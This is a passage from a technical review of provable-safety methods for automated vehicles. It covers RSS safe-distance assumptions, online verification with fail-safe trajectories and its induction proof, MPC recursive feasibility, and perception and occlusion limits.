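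So the standard specifies which assumptions a developer has to make, but not the values to use. If one developer chose 6 m/s² for the lead vehicle's braking and another chose 10, their safe gaps in the worked example would be 45 and 66 metres. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice (IEEE, 2024), offers guidance on choosing such values, updating them as a scene unfolds and validating the choice. The working group notes that complying with it doesn't guarantee safety either.

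In January 2022 the working group knew of only two relevant numbers in regulation. A German rule lets developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure is a weak precedent because it classifies the automated car's own braking and sets no limit for other road users.

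Unlike legal safety, IEEE 2846 includes scenarios in which pedestrians cross against the signal and drivers ignore someone else's right of way. A developer who follows the standard therefore can't leave out a behaviour merely because it is illegal.

### Friction, slopes and brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines RSS. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, supported the project. Koopman and his colleagues accept the RSS formula for common situations but doubt that anyone can know the numbers that go into it.

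The ego vehicle's braking depends on the road. With a friction coefficient of 0.41, a car can brake at about 4 m/s² on the flat. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces this to about 3 m/s², which accounts for the difference between the 58-metre and 86-metre gaps. Bends also reduce braking, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² and turning uses 3, the car can brake at only 4. Worn or hot brakes, puddles and cold tyres can reduce braking further.

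The worst values for both cars can occur together, even though a hill that reduces the ego vehicle's braking usually reduces the lead car's too. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car that brakes hard on a cleared track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. The lead car's maximum braking is also unknown. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some owners fit better brakes or tyres. A boulder that falls in front of the lead car can stop it faster than any brakes could. A spilled load can make the road slippery in the middle of an emergency stop, as in Koopman and colleagues' example of a cargo of slime eels.

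Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for two cars at 25 m/s under many combinations of braking ability. The gap is about 40 metres when both cars have good brakes. It falls to 1.4 metres when the ego vehicle brakes far better than the lead car, and rises to 727 metres when the ego vehicle is on ice behind a car that can stop almost instantly. A developer who wants one gap for all conditions would have to choose the largest, which nobody would accept on a dry summer road.

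They also found an error in the formula. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is sufficient only if the lead car brakes harder than the ego vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this condition in their proof but don't state it in the result. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4, and the response time and acceleration are as before. The original formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the ego vehicle would stop well short of the lead car's final position. But the ego vehicle closes 0.75 metres during its response time and another 1.1 metres before its speed falls to the lead car's, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid hitting the lead car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a term that covers this case. The correction is small, but it shows that a published proof can depend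 on an unstated condition that real cars don't always meet.

Koopman and colleagues address the larger problem by dividing the ODD into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill. Each has its own limits on braking and therefore its own safe gap, and the proof holds within each. It remains uncertain whether the vehicle has chosen the right micro-ODD, and they admit that this can look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another. The division does make testing easier, because engineers can reproduce the worst case of each micro-ODD on a test track. But the vehicle has to choose correctly before braking starts. If it can't detect black ice, it has to assume ice wherever ice is plausible, as Koopman and colleagues propose for bridges in near-freezing weather.

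### Is RSS formal enough to check?

Pek and Althoff object to RSS partly because it relies on other road users following common-sense rules, which they may not do. This is true, but the same objection applies to the Munich method, which assumes that other road users follow traffic rules until one of them visibly breaks one. Neither method can avoid making some assumption of this kind.

Their second objection is that RSS has no formal specification, which makes it hard to check a trajectory while the vehicle drives. Other researchers have since supplied much of the missing specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the lengthwise part of RSS and proves that it prevents collisions, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. The method also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, so researchers can run the code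 in simulation and look for places where the simulated cars depart from the model. A proof-checking program accepts only conditions that somebody has written down, so it protects well against the kind of gap that Koopman and colleagues found.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) expresses an RSS rule as a condition and a response. The rule is valid if carrying out the response from any state that meets the condition never leads to a collision. In car-following, the condition is that the gap exceeds *d*, and the response is to brake. A computer can check such a condition many times a second, which largely answers the second objection for car-following. Formal work on junctions, car parks and mixed traffic would have to cover much more complicated definitions.

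### Drivers who break the rules

Some rule-breaking by other drivers, such as habitual speeding, is manageable as long as the ego vehicle can see the car in time. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left across oncoming traffic and needs five seconds to clear the junction. The speed limit is 50 km/h and the nearest oncoming car is 80 metres away. At the limit, that car would cover 69 metres in five seconds, so the turn is safe. At 70 km/h, it would cover 97 metres and hit the ego vehicle. If the sensors measure the higher speed before the turn begins, the Munich method drops the assumption that the car obeys the limit, and the ego vehicle waits.

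Other violations happen without warning. A driver who runs a red light may look like one who is about to brake, and an overtaking driver is in the proper lane until the moment of pulling out. Dropping an assumption after it has been violated helps only if there is still time to respond. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand whether to include such behaviour in *W(s)*. If *W(s)* includes running red lights, the ego vehicle must slow down at green lights whenever a car on the side road could still enter the junction. If it doesn't, the claim of a safe plan does not cover one of the more dangerous things that people do on the road.

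Under RSS, a green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but it must still brake if a car is already stuck in the junction and there is room to stop. It does not have to prepare in case another car runs the red light.

### People on foot

Pedestrians' movements are harder to bound than cars', because pedestrians can start, stop and turn almost on the spot. What RSS assumes about them depends on the street. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and the ego vehicle has to allow for a person standing there to move in any direction. At a red light, RSS assumes, as legal safety does, that a waiting pedestrian will stay put, so the ego vehicle may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the vehicle must stop if it still has room.

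Assumptions about how quickly pedestrians can accelerate vary widely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a standing pedestrian accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, which takes the person half a metre. With the same parameters, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres for someone running at 10 km/h, although the same calculation yields only about 5 metres. Pek and colleagues limit pedestrian acceleration to 0.6 m/s² in their simulations. At that rate, a person who accelerates from rest for two seconds covers 1.2 metres. At 2 m/s², the person covers 4 metres, enough to cross a typical traffic lane, so a planner could prove a trajectory safe with the lower value and reject it with the higher one.

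Measured pedestrian speeds vary too widely to settle, by themselves, what a developer should assume. IEEE's presentation lists speeds from earlier research, with averages of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for people at crossings and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source. Another source gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run. A developer who used the highest recorded value would have to assume that every pedestrian could run that fast. Koschi, Pek and colleagues developed occupancy sets for pedestrians, with and without marked structures such as pavements and crossings. These sets make the assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

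### Caution against progress

Wider assumptions make the guarantee apply to more of what really happens, but they leave the vehicle less room to move. The table below uses the RSS formula to give rough estimates of this loss of room for a lane in which every car is 5 metres long, travels at 25 m/s and keeps exactly the safe gap. Response time and ego acceleration are as in the worked example.

| Ego braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
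|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 8 | 58 | 1,420 |
| 4 | 10 | 66 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 8 | 86 | 990 |
| 4 | no limit | 97 | 880 |

For comparison, the two-second rule gives a gap of 50 metres and about 1,640 cars an hour. In the last row, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap, and the ego vehicle then has to brake to restore the distance.

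In city traffic the problem is worse, because a cautious vehicle may not move at all. Koopman and colleagues write that if an automated vehicle assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked car, the result would be permanent gridlock. Occupancy sets have a similar effect over longer times, as Da showed with the slow car whose possible positions soon fill both lanes. *Don’t double it* (2026) notes that worst-case assumptions can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make the automated vehicle unpredictable to others, which creates new dangers.

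Several methods give the vehicle back some room to manoeuvre without giving up the guarantee. Da's strategies let the vehicle respond to what it sees later, and micro-ODDs relax the limits when conditions are good. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, take into account that road users affect one another, which their earlier sets ignored. For example, a car stuck behind a lorry in a single lane can't be 50 metres ahead of the lorry two seconds later, however powerful its engine is. A planner can also limit the growth of the sets by verifying only a short stretch of each trajectory, followed by an emergency stop. All of these methods exclude futures that can't happen or that the vehicle doesn't yet need to deal with. None of them helps when the behaviour that blocks the road is possible and imminent but unlikely, so the developer then has to choose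 between making the vehicle wait and accepting a risk.

### What evidence could support an assumption

The most direct evidence is naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic whose drivers have no instructions from the researchers. With enough data, a developer can estimate how often lead cars brake harder than 8 m/s², or how often somebody enters a junction on red. The recordings must match the ODD. IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move and found gaps for some parts of the world and some kinds of vulnerable road user. Violation rates also change with conditions. Koopman and colleagues suggest extra caution around a stadium after a World Cup match, when a yearly average would be misleading.

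People may also treat an automated vehicle differently from other cars, so data collected before deployment may not show how they will behave around it. Drivers who learn that it always yields may cut in more often, and pedestrians may step out more readily. The developer therefore has to keep measuring their behavior after deployment. Assumptions about the vehicle's own brakes are easier to support, because engineers can test the brakes directly and the vehicle can check them during a trip by braking occasionally.

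A violation rate alone doesn't determine the risk, because most violations do no harm. In the worked example with a gap of 58 metres, suppose the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the ego vehicle was accelerating and can brake only at 4 m/s², it hits the lead car at about 8 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops with 34 metres to spare. The formula combines several worst cases that rarely occur together, and this hidden margin absorbs many violations. So the evidence needs two parts:

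fatal collisions per hour = violations per hour × probability that a violation is fatal

If the overall target is one death per 10⁹ hours, shared equally among the six premises, violations by other road users can cause at most one fatal collision per 6 × 10⁹ hours. If one violation in 10,000 is fatal, violations can occur at most once in 600,000 hours of driving. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.8 million hours of relevant recordings with no violations. That is a lot of data, but far less than the developer would need to measure the rate of deaths directly.

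If the violation is common, say once in 100 hours, no more than one in 60 million can be allowed to be fatal. No developer could show by counting that the rate is this low, so *W(s)* must include the behaviour, even if it is illegal, and the vehicle must have a safe plan for it.

IEEE 2846 defines "reasonably foreseeable" as technically possible with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Read literally, this includes nearly everything that drivers do in a large city, because with enough cameras almost any violation has a measurable rate. The standard gives no rate below which a developer may ignore a behaviour, so developers and regulators have to set one. Their choice determines which behaviours the claim of a safe plan covers.

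## Proving that the planner always keeps a safe fallback

Once a developer has fixed *W(s)*, the planner must find a plan that is safe under every behaviour in it, several times a second and often in untested scenes. The complexity results make it unlikely that any planner finds every such plan. But a vehicle that already has a safe plan doesn't need a new one. If it stores that plan and replaces it only with one that has passed the same check, the planner can fail without putting anyone in danger.

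Engineers call this approach online verification, because the software checks each plan while the vehicle is driving. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried an early form of it on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their guarantee covered the behaviours and uncertainties in their model, as long as the area the ego vehicle might occupy never overlapped the area any other road user might occupy. Pek and Althoff proved that their version works for an unlimited time and tested it on a BMW.

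### One planning cycle

An ordinary motion planner first proposes an intended trajectory, which is comfortable but accounts for only the most likely motion of each road user. The safety layer, which is separate software between the planner and the controller, then computes the other road users' occupancy sets.

Next, the safety layer looks for the time-to-react, the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the vehicle can still get to safety whatever other road users do within the assumptions. The trajectory up to that moment is its safe part. The layer then plans a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment. This emergency motion stays clear of all occupancy sets and ends in an invariably safe state, from which the vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. The safe part and the fail-safe trajectory together form a verified plan, and the vehicle may execute only verified plans.

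```
stored ← stay at a standstill
in every planning cycle:
    I ← intended trajectory, starting where "stored" will have
        taken the vehicle when the next cycle begins
    O ← occupancy sets of all detected road users
    S ← states that the layer can show to be invariably safe, given O
    t ← last moment at which I is still in S      (time-to-react)
    F ← trajectory from I(t) that avoids O and ends in S
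    if the layer finds t and F before the deadline:
        stored ← I up to t, then F
    in the next cycle, execute "stored"
```

In one of the BMW tests, the time-to-react was 3.25 seconds, which is how long the car could follow its comfortable trajectory before it had to swerve. In ordinary traffic it would rarely reach that point, because the next cycle usually produces a new verified plan whose emergency part begins later. Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible so that the layer seldom interferes. The late start also gives the sensors time to rule out some of the possible behaviours.

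The time needed to check a plan depends on how many road users are nearby. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a coarse model that quickly gives a cautious answer, then refines the model while time remains. If the coarse model already shows that a new plan is safe, the layer can accept it at once. If time runs out before any model shows this, the vehicle keeps its stored plan.

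### End states that stay safe

Occupancy sets, the areas other road users could reach, cannot show that a vehicle will be safe forever, because they grow with the prediction horizon until they fill the road. The viability kernel, the set of all states from which the vehicle can stay safe forever, would give the exact answer but takes too long to compute. Pek and Althoff instead compute a smaller set of states from which one of two simple manoeuvres is certain to keep the vehicle safe.

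The first manoeuvre is braking. Behind a vehicle that can brake at least as hard, the ego vehicle can always stop in time if it keeps the RSS distance, without the allowance for speeding up during the reaction time:

v²/2a − v_b²/2b + vδ

Here *v* is the ego vehicle's speed, *a* its braking and *δ* its reaction time, while *v_b* and *b* are the speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. By the same reasoning as in RSS, a vehicle that keeps this gap stays safe indefinitely.

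The second manoeuvre is a swerve into the next lane. If the ego vehicle has to move sideways by *e* and can accelerate sideways at *a_y*, the swerve takes √(2e/a_y) + δ seconds. The gap has to be at least the distance the ego vehicle covers in that time, minus the distance the vehicle ahead covers while braking as hard as it can.

In the BMW tests, *a* was 4 m/s², *a_y* was 8 m/s², *e* was 3.5 metres and *δ* was 0.3 seconds. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), the car would need 23 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle but only 15 metres to swerve past it. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking needs less room than swerving. The swerve formula gives only the time needed to get clear of the lane. A car that steered at the limit all the way across would reach the next lane with a sideways speed of about 7.5 m/s, so the layer must still find a complete trajectory that straightens out there.

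The layer first checks whether braking alone is enough, since passengers usually prefer it. If not, it calculates the sideways acceleration that the swerve requires and limits braking to the remaining grip. For example, if the tyres can supply 8 m/s² and the swerve takes 4.8 m/s², then 6.4 m/s² remains for braking, because the squares of the two accelerations add up to the square of the total. The layer then checks whether there is room to pass between the occupancy sets. If there isn't, it ends the attempt immediately and the vehicle uses its stored plan.

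To make this fast enough, Pek and Althoff plan the lengthwise and sideways motion separately and use only linear constraints. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so they replace its curve with straight segments that lie on or above it. With three equal segments between 0 and 15 m/s and braking of 4 m/s², the required gap is at most 0.8 metres too long and never too short. These simplifications can make the layer miss a safe plan without making it accept an unsafe one.

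### The induction

Let *Q(k)* be the statement that in cycle *k* the vehicle has a stored plan that avoids collisions under every allowed behaviour and ends in an invariably safe state. Pek and Althoff sketch a proof that *Q(k)* is true for every *k*.

In the **base case**, the vehicle is stopped somewhere it can safely remain. Its stored plan is to stay there, so *Q(0)* is true.

**Step.** Suppose *Q(k)* is true. While the vehicle executes its stored plan, the layer tries to verify a new one.

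- If the layer succeeds, the vehicle stores the new plan. This plan has the required property because the layer has just checked it.
- If the layer fails, the vehicle keeps the rest of the old plan. The old plan was safe under every behaviour in *W(sₖ)*, which includes what the others have just done and anything they may still do. The rest of the plan is therefore safe too.

In both cases *Q(k+1)* is true, so the vehicle has a safe plan in every cycle. It also has the plan before the deadline, because it only needs to read the plan from memory.

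The proof doesn't establish that a safe plan exists in every situation within the ODD. It establishes that the vehicle never gets into a situation without one, because each verified plan leads only through situations in which the rest of that plan is still safe. In the formula for the claim, the rule reduces *R*, the set of situations the vehicle can reach. The proof relies on these premises:

1. The vehicle starts in an invariably safe state.
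2. When the layer checks a plan, the occupancy sets include every road user who could get in its way. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect each obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view.
3. Road users keep to the behavioural assumptions for as long as the plan runs. In symbols, *W(sₖ₊₁)* may contain only continuations of behaviours that were already in *W(sₖ)*. The assumptions can become stricter from one cycle to the next but not looser.
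4. The end state remains safe for as long as the vehicle stays in it.
5. The layer never accepts a plan that touches an occupancy set, though it may reject plans that are safe.
6. The vehicle follows the stored plan closely enough. Pek and Althoff mention ways to allow for deviations, such as enlarging the obstacles, but leave them to other work.

These premises don't require the planner to find a safe plan whenever one exists, because the vehicle can fall back on its stored plan. For the same reason, Pek and colleagues argue that manufacturers could change the motion planner, or use machine learning in it, without recertifying it. Only the safety layer would need certification, and their prototype modules have just a few thousand lines of code.

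The proof does not guarantee that the vehicle makes progress. A layer that rejected every plan would leave the vehicle parked, and *Q(k)* would still be true in every cycle. Tests therefore have to show that the method works on a real vehicle and lets it drive.

### Tests with deliberately bad planners

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series at speeds up to 15 m/s. They describe three in detail.

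In the first, they replaced the motion planner with a malicious one that targeted random speeds and steered from side to side with random frequency and amplitude, always within the car's physical limits. They put a foam dummy car in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the dummy. After 7 seconds it reached the time-to-react, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it directly in front of the dummy.

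In the second, a simulated car 45 metres ahead moved into the BMW's lane and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder. Swerving allowed it to react a quarter of a second later than braking would have.

In the third scene, a pedestrian stepped into the lane at 1.5 m/s. Pek and Althoff timed this so that braking would not be enough, and the BMW swerved into the next lane and then stopped. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any experiment. Checking took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three scenes.

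The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. This is good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, and that safety does not depend on the quality of the intended trajectory. It is weaker evidence about traffic, because the other moving car existed only in the BMW's software, and the pedestrian was a stationary foam figure to which the software gave simulated motion. The experiments therefore couldn't show how well the BMW would track real moving road users, or how often real people would break the assumptions.

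*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) reports tests on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The automated vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its intended planner was unaware of other road users. According to Tech Briefs, the tests ran in a virtual model built from data collected on drives through Munich. Pek's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports the same result for planners that actively ignored other road users and for planners that used machine learning, including at urban accident hotspots.

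"Safe" in these studies means legally safe, so the result follows from the proof if the software is correct. The simulations test the software more than the theory. They could have revealed a programming error or an unstated condition, but apparently did not in the scenes tested. They could reveal that the assumptions were too narrow for Munich only if someone in the recordings broke them.

### How often the fallback takes over

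To find out how much the layer would interfere, Pek and Althoff recorded a person driving a BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich on a Wednesday afternoon in March 2019. They later treated the driver's current steering and pedal input as the intended trajectory and calculated whether the layer would have accepted it.

Pek and Althoff report the drive with the most interventions. The layer made 6,157 checks and accepted 6,056 of them. In the other 101, or 1.6%, the car would have had to execute its stored fail-safe trajectory. They examined each of these by hand.

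| Reason for the failed check | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unnecessary |
| Solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 | Unnecessary |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | Unnecessary |

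By this count, just under half of the interventions were justified. The true share may be lower, because some of the 18 uncertain situations may have been harmless. In 14 checks, or about one in 440, the solver failed to find a safe plan that existed. Without a stored plan, each of these failures would have left the car with no verified motion to execute.

The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers wouldn't immediately notice the interventions, which seems optimistic given that slowdown. If a driver following closely hit the slowing BMW, the BMW would still count as legally safe, but the layer would have contributed to a crash that the human driver avoided.

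Most of the unnecessary interventions are probably easy to remove by adding right-of-way rules to the prediction. *W(s)* will then no longer include an oncoming car turning across the BMW's path when that car has to give way. But if an oncoming driver does turn without giving way, the BMW will have no plan that covers it.

The layer never controlled the car, so the recordings measure how much it would have interfered, not whether it would have kept the car safe. With the layer active, the BMW would have slowed down before it got too close to the vehicle ahead. The human driver kept going, so later checks in the same episode cover situations the automated car might never have reached.

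### The same proof in model predictive control

Many planners use model predictive control (MPC). In each cycle, an MPC planner calculates the best plan over a fixed number of steps *N* and executes only the first step. The planner is recursively feasible if a solution in one cycle guarantees a solution in the next. Engineers usually prove this by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set. Wang and colleagues used the states where *V ≥ 0* as that set.

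Suppose that the plan in this cycle goes through the states *x₀, x₁, …, x_N*, and that *x_N* lies in the terminal set. In the next cycle the vehicle is at *x₁*. It can use the rest of the old plan and add one step:

x₁, x₂, …, x_N, x_{N+1}

A fallback controller, such as one that brakes, supplies the last step of the new plan and keeps the vehicle inside the terminal set. The new plan is acceptable if three conditions hold. First, the terminal set must be collision-free and invariant, meaning the vehicle never leaves it under the fallback controller. Second, the regions the planner now predicts for other road users must stay within those it predicted before. Third, the vehicle must have actually reached *x₁*.

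The MPC proof makes the same argument as Pek and Althoff's induction, with the terminal set in place of the invariably safe set. The main difference is what happens when the planner fails. The MPC proof shows that a solution exists in the next cycle, but the solver still has to find it in time. When Pek and Althoff's planner fails, the vehicle executes its previous plan. An MPC system can do the same if its designers have it store the last plan.

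The MPC proof is also more sensitive to measurement noise, because it requires new predictions to fit inside the old ones. A noisy measurement can shift another car's predicted region slightly sideways, so that the old plan fails the new check even though that car has done nothing unusual. With a stored plan, only the other car's real movements have to stay inside the old region.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the terminal-set argument to cars. Its planner calculates two trajectories at once. The nominal trajectory avoids the predicted motion of other vehicles, and the contingency trajectory avoids every motion they could make within a learned range of accelerations. The two trajectories share their first five steps (0.4 seconds), so the vehicle can still choose the contingency trajectory after those steps.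 The planner starts with a narrow range for each driver and widens it whenever that driver's acceleration falls outside it.

The proof of recursive feasibility and safety assumes that the terminal set stays invariant and clear of other vehicles beyond the planning horizon. This relies on a further assumption that drivers won't behave in an excessively irrational or hostile way after that point. That is reasonable for many roads, but the proof takes as given most of what happens after the first four seconds.

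The proof also applies only until *N* steps before the next time a driver goes beyond the learned range. In the simulations, *N* was 50 and each step lasted 0.08 seconds, so the guarantee ends four seconds before the driver exceeds the range, and nobody knows at the time that it has ended. This will happen often at first, because the initial range in the experiments allowed only 0.2 m/s² of acceleration or braking, which almost any driver who touches the brakes exceeds. Yang and colleagues chose such a low value to test the learning.

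The theorem also requires a safety parameter *α* of 1 and curves of at least order 50, but the experiments used 0.8 and 10. With *α* at 0.8, the vehicle must keep at least a fifth of its safety margin from one step to the next, so the planner can reject the old plan even if it is still collision-free. A curve of order 10 generally can't reproduce the old plan plus the added step. Yang and colleagues argue that the guarantee extends to trajectories joined from several low-order curves, which engineers would prefer in practice.

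Their results are still encouraging. In cut-in scenes from recorded American motorway traffic, their planner had no collisions and averaged 19.3 m/s. A version that assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² from the start also had no collisions, but averaged only 15.8 m/s. Two planners that relied on a single predicted motion collided in 27% and 18% of runs. These percentages match three and two runs out of eleven, so there may have been very few scenes.

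*SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) makes a more limited claim for a drone that flies among moving obstacles. It proves that each trajectory is collision-free throughout, including between time steps. The proof assumes that the obstacles' speeds and the errors in their measured positions have known limits, that their sizes are never underestimated, and that the drone follows its trajectory exactly. The paper doesn't prove that the next cycle will produce another trajectory, and it describes recursive feasibility among moving obstacles as an open problem. If replanning fails, the drone continues on its old trajectory and hovers if that runs out.

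The drone completed all twelve test flights among moving obstacles safely. But hovering is not an invariably safe state under the proof's assumptions, because an obstacle that may fly or roll in any direction can eventually reach the drone. A car on the shoulder is no harder to hit, and Pek and Althoff can treat its position as safe only because they assume other drivers will not run into it. So whether the induction can be used at all depends on how much *W(s)* excludes.

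### Where the induction breaks

A stored plan can become unsafe when a road user appears who was in none of the earlier occupancy sets. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12.5 m/s, and its stored plan is to continue for one second and then brake at 4 m/s². A cyclist comes out of a hidden driveway 20 metres ahead and stops in the lane. The stored plan would hit the cyclist at almost 10 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would stop the vehicle in 13.5 metres, so a safe plan exists, but the planner has to find it. The developer can prevent this by adding imaginary road users wherever the sensors cannot see, as Kondo and colleagues do at the edges of unobserved space. How well this works depends on what the vehicle can perceive.

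A road user can also break an assumption after the layer has verified the plan. The BMW experiments used an assumed maximum of 5 m/s² for other vehicles' braking. If both cars travel at 12.5 m/s and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the braking formula gives a safe gap of 7.7 metres. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the ego vehicle follows its verified plan and hits the lead car at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Harder braking could prevent the crash, but the stored plan doesn't include it.

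When the Munich method then drops the broken assumption for that driver, *W(sₖ₊₁)* becomes larger than the continuations of *W(sₖ)*, so the induction no longer applies. The layer may find a new plan that is safe under the wider set. If it doesn't, the vehicle executes the stored plan without a safety guarantee.

The end state can stop being safe while the vehicle is in it. For example, a road authority may open a hard shoulder to rush-hour traffic after the vehicle has stopped there. The layer would then have to verify a plan for driving away, and it might not find one in dense traffic. The induction therefore also needs evidence that the vehicle chooses good places to stop.

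Finally, the vehicle may not start in a safe state. The base case assumes a standstill, but a driver might switch on an automated system at motorway speed. A driver who follows the two-second rule at 25 m/s leaves a gap of 50 metres, less than the 58 metres in the RSS example, so the system would take over without a verified braking plan. It could wait to take over until it has verified one, or take over and increase the gap first, but the guarantee would not apply while it was increasing the gap.

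The vehicle also needs a new base case after any violation that doesn't end in a crash, and the guarantee resumes only when the layer has verified a plan under the current assumptions. Over a year of driving, the proof therefore covers many separate periods with gaps between them. A developer can record how often these gaps occur and how long they last, because the layer detects when it has failed to verify a plan and when a tracked road user has broken an assumption. The recordings would miss gaps caused by road users that the sensors never detected.

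## Whether the vehicle perceives enough to plan safely

The induction proof applies to the scene that the vehicle's software constructs from sensor data, which can differ from the scene on the road. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car following another car along a lane in 54 combinations of road shape, weather and controller. The controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking. The car finished all 54 runs safely when the simulator gave the controllers the true positions, but it left its lane or hit the lead car in 45 runs when they relied on two neural networks that interpreted camera images.

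The nine safe runs were all in clear weather. Miao and colleagues chose extreme conditions, such as heavy fog and rain, for the other 45, so the result doesn't show how often cameras fail on real roads. But the controllers were the same in both sets, so perception errors must have caused the failures.

### What the proof needs from perception

Let *Ô(t)* be the ground that, by the safety layer's calculation, the detected road users and obstacles could cover at time *t*. A verified plan stays clear of *Ô(t)*, but a safe plan has to stay clear of *O(w,t)*, the ground that other road users and obstacles really cover. The proof therefore applies to the road only if:

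O(w,t) ⊆ Ô(t)  for every w ∈ W(s) and every t ≥ 0

Everything that could get in the vehicle's way must be inside the computed area. The layer can allow for small measurement errors if the developer knows how large they can be. For example, if another car's measured position can be wrong by 0.5 metres and its speed by 1 m/s, the layer can extend the area predicted for that car three seconds ahead by 3.5 metres at each end. The vehicle then has less room to drive in, but the proof still holds.

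If the sensors miss an object, there is no predicted area to extend. The vehicle can handle such an object only by allowing for undetected objects, which is easiest in areas it can identify as outside its sensors' view.

### Stopping within the visible distance

A car that may find a stationary obstacle just beyond its view has to be able to stop within the distance that it can see to be clear. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *b* its braking and *d* the clear distance, the rule is:

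v·t + v²/2b ≤ d

The highest permitted speed is therefore *b(√(t² + 2d/b) − t)*. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this gives:

| Clear distance | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 26 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |

The rule assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a cyclist may come towards the car at 5 m/s, the car has to stop before the cyclist reaches it, so a clear distance of 15 metres permits 24 km/h instead of 39 km/h.

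The rule also fails when somebody emerges closer than *d*. Suppose the road ahead is clear for 15 metres and the car drives at 39 km/h past a row of parked vans. A child runs out from between two of them, 6 metres ahead. The car covers 5.4 of those metres before it starts to brake, and hits the child at about 37 km/h. It would have had to drive at 22 km/h to stop within 6 metres, and at 10 km/h to stop within 2 metres. A developer who includes such a child in *W(s)* at every gap between parked vehicles gets the gridlock that Koopman and colleagues described. Driving further from the vans helps a little, because a child running at 3 m/s takes a third of a second to cover each extra metre.

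Such situations have led to collisions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three that involved driverless Waymo vehicles. In October 2023, one in San Francisco hit a car that had been behind a city bus. In February 2024, another in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In April 2024, one in Phoenix collided with a car that was turning left, which an SUV in the next lane had blocked from view. The injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame.

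### Hidden vehicles at junctions

At a junction, the danger usually comes from moving traffic, so the vehicle has to consider where a hidden car could be a few seconds later. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) uses a four-step method to extend the Munich occupancy sets to cars that the sensors have not detected.

1. Draw the boundary of the area that the sensors can see, and use a map to find where it crosses a lane.
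2. Discard the crossings that don't matter, such as those on lanes that never meet the ego vehicle's route and those where traffic is driving out of view.
3. Place one imaginary vehicle at each remaining crossing. It may be anywhere along that part of the boundary, at any speed from zero to 110% of the limit, with a heading up to 22.5 degrees either side of the lane's direction.
4. Compute the occupancy set for all these possibilities together, and accept a trajectory only if it stays clear of the set.

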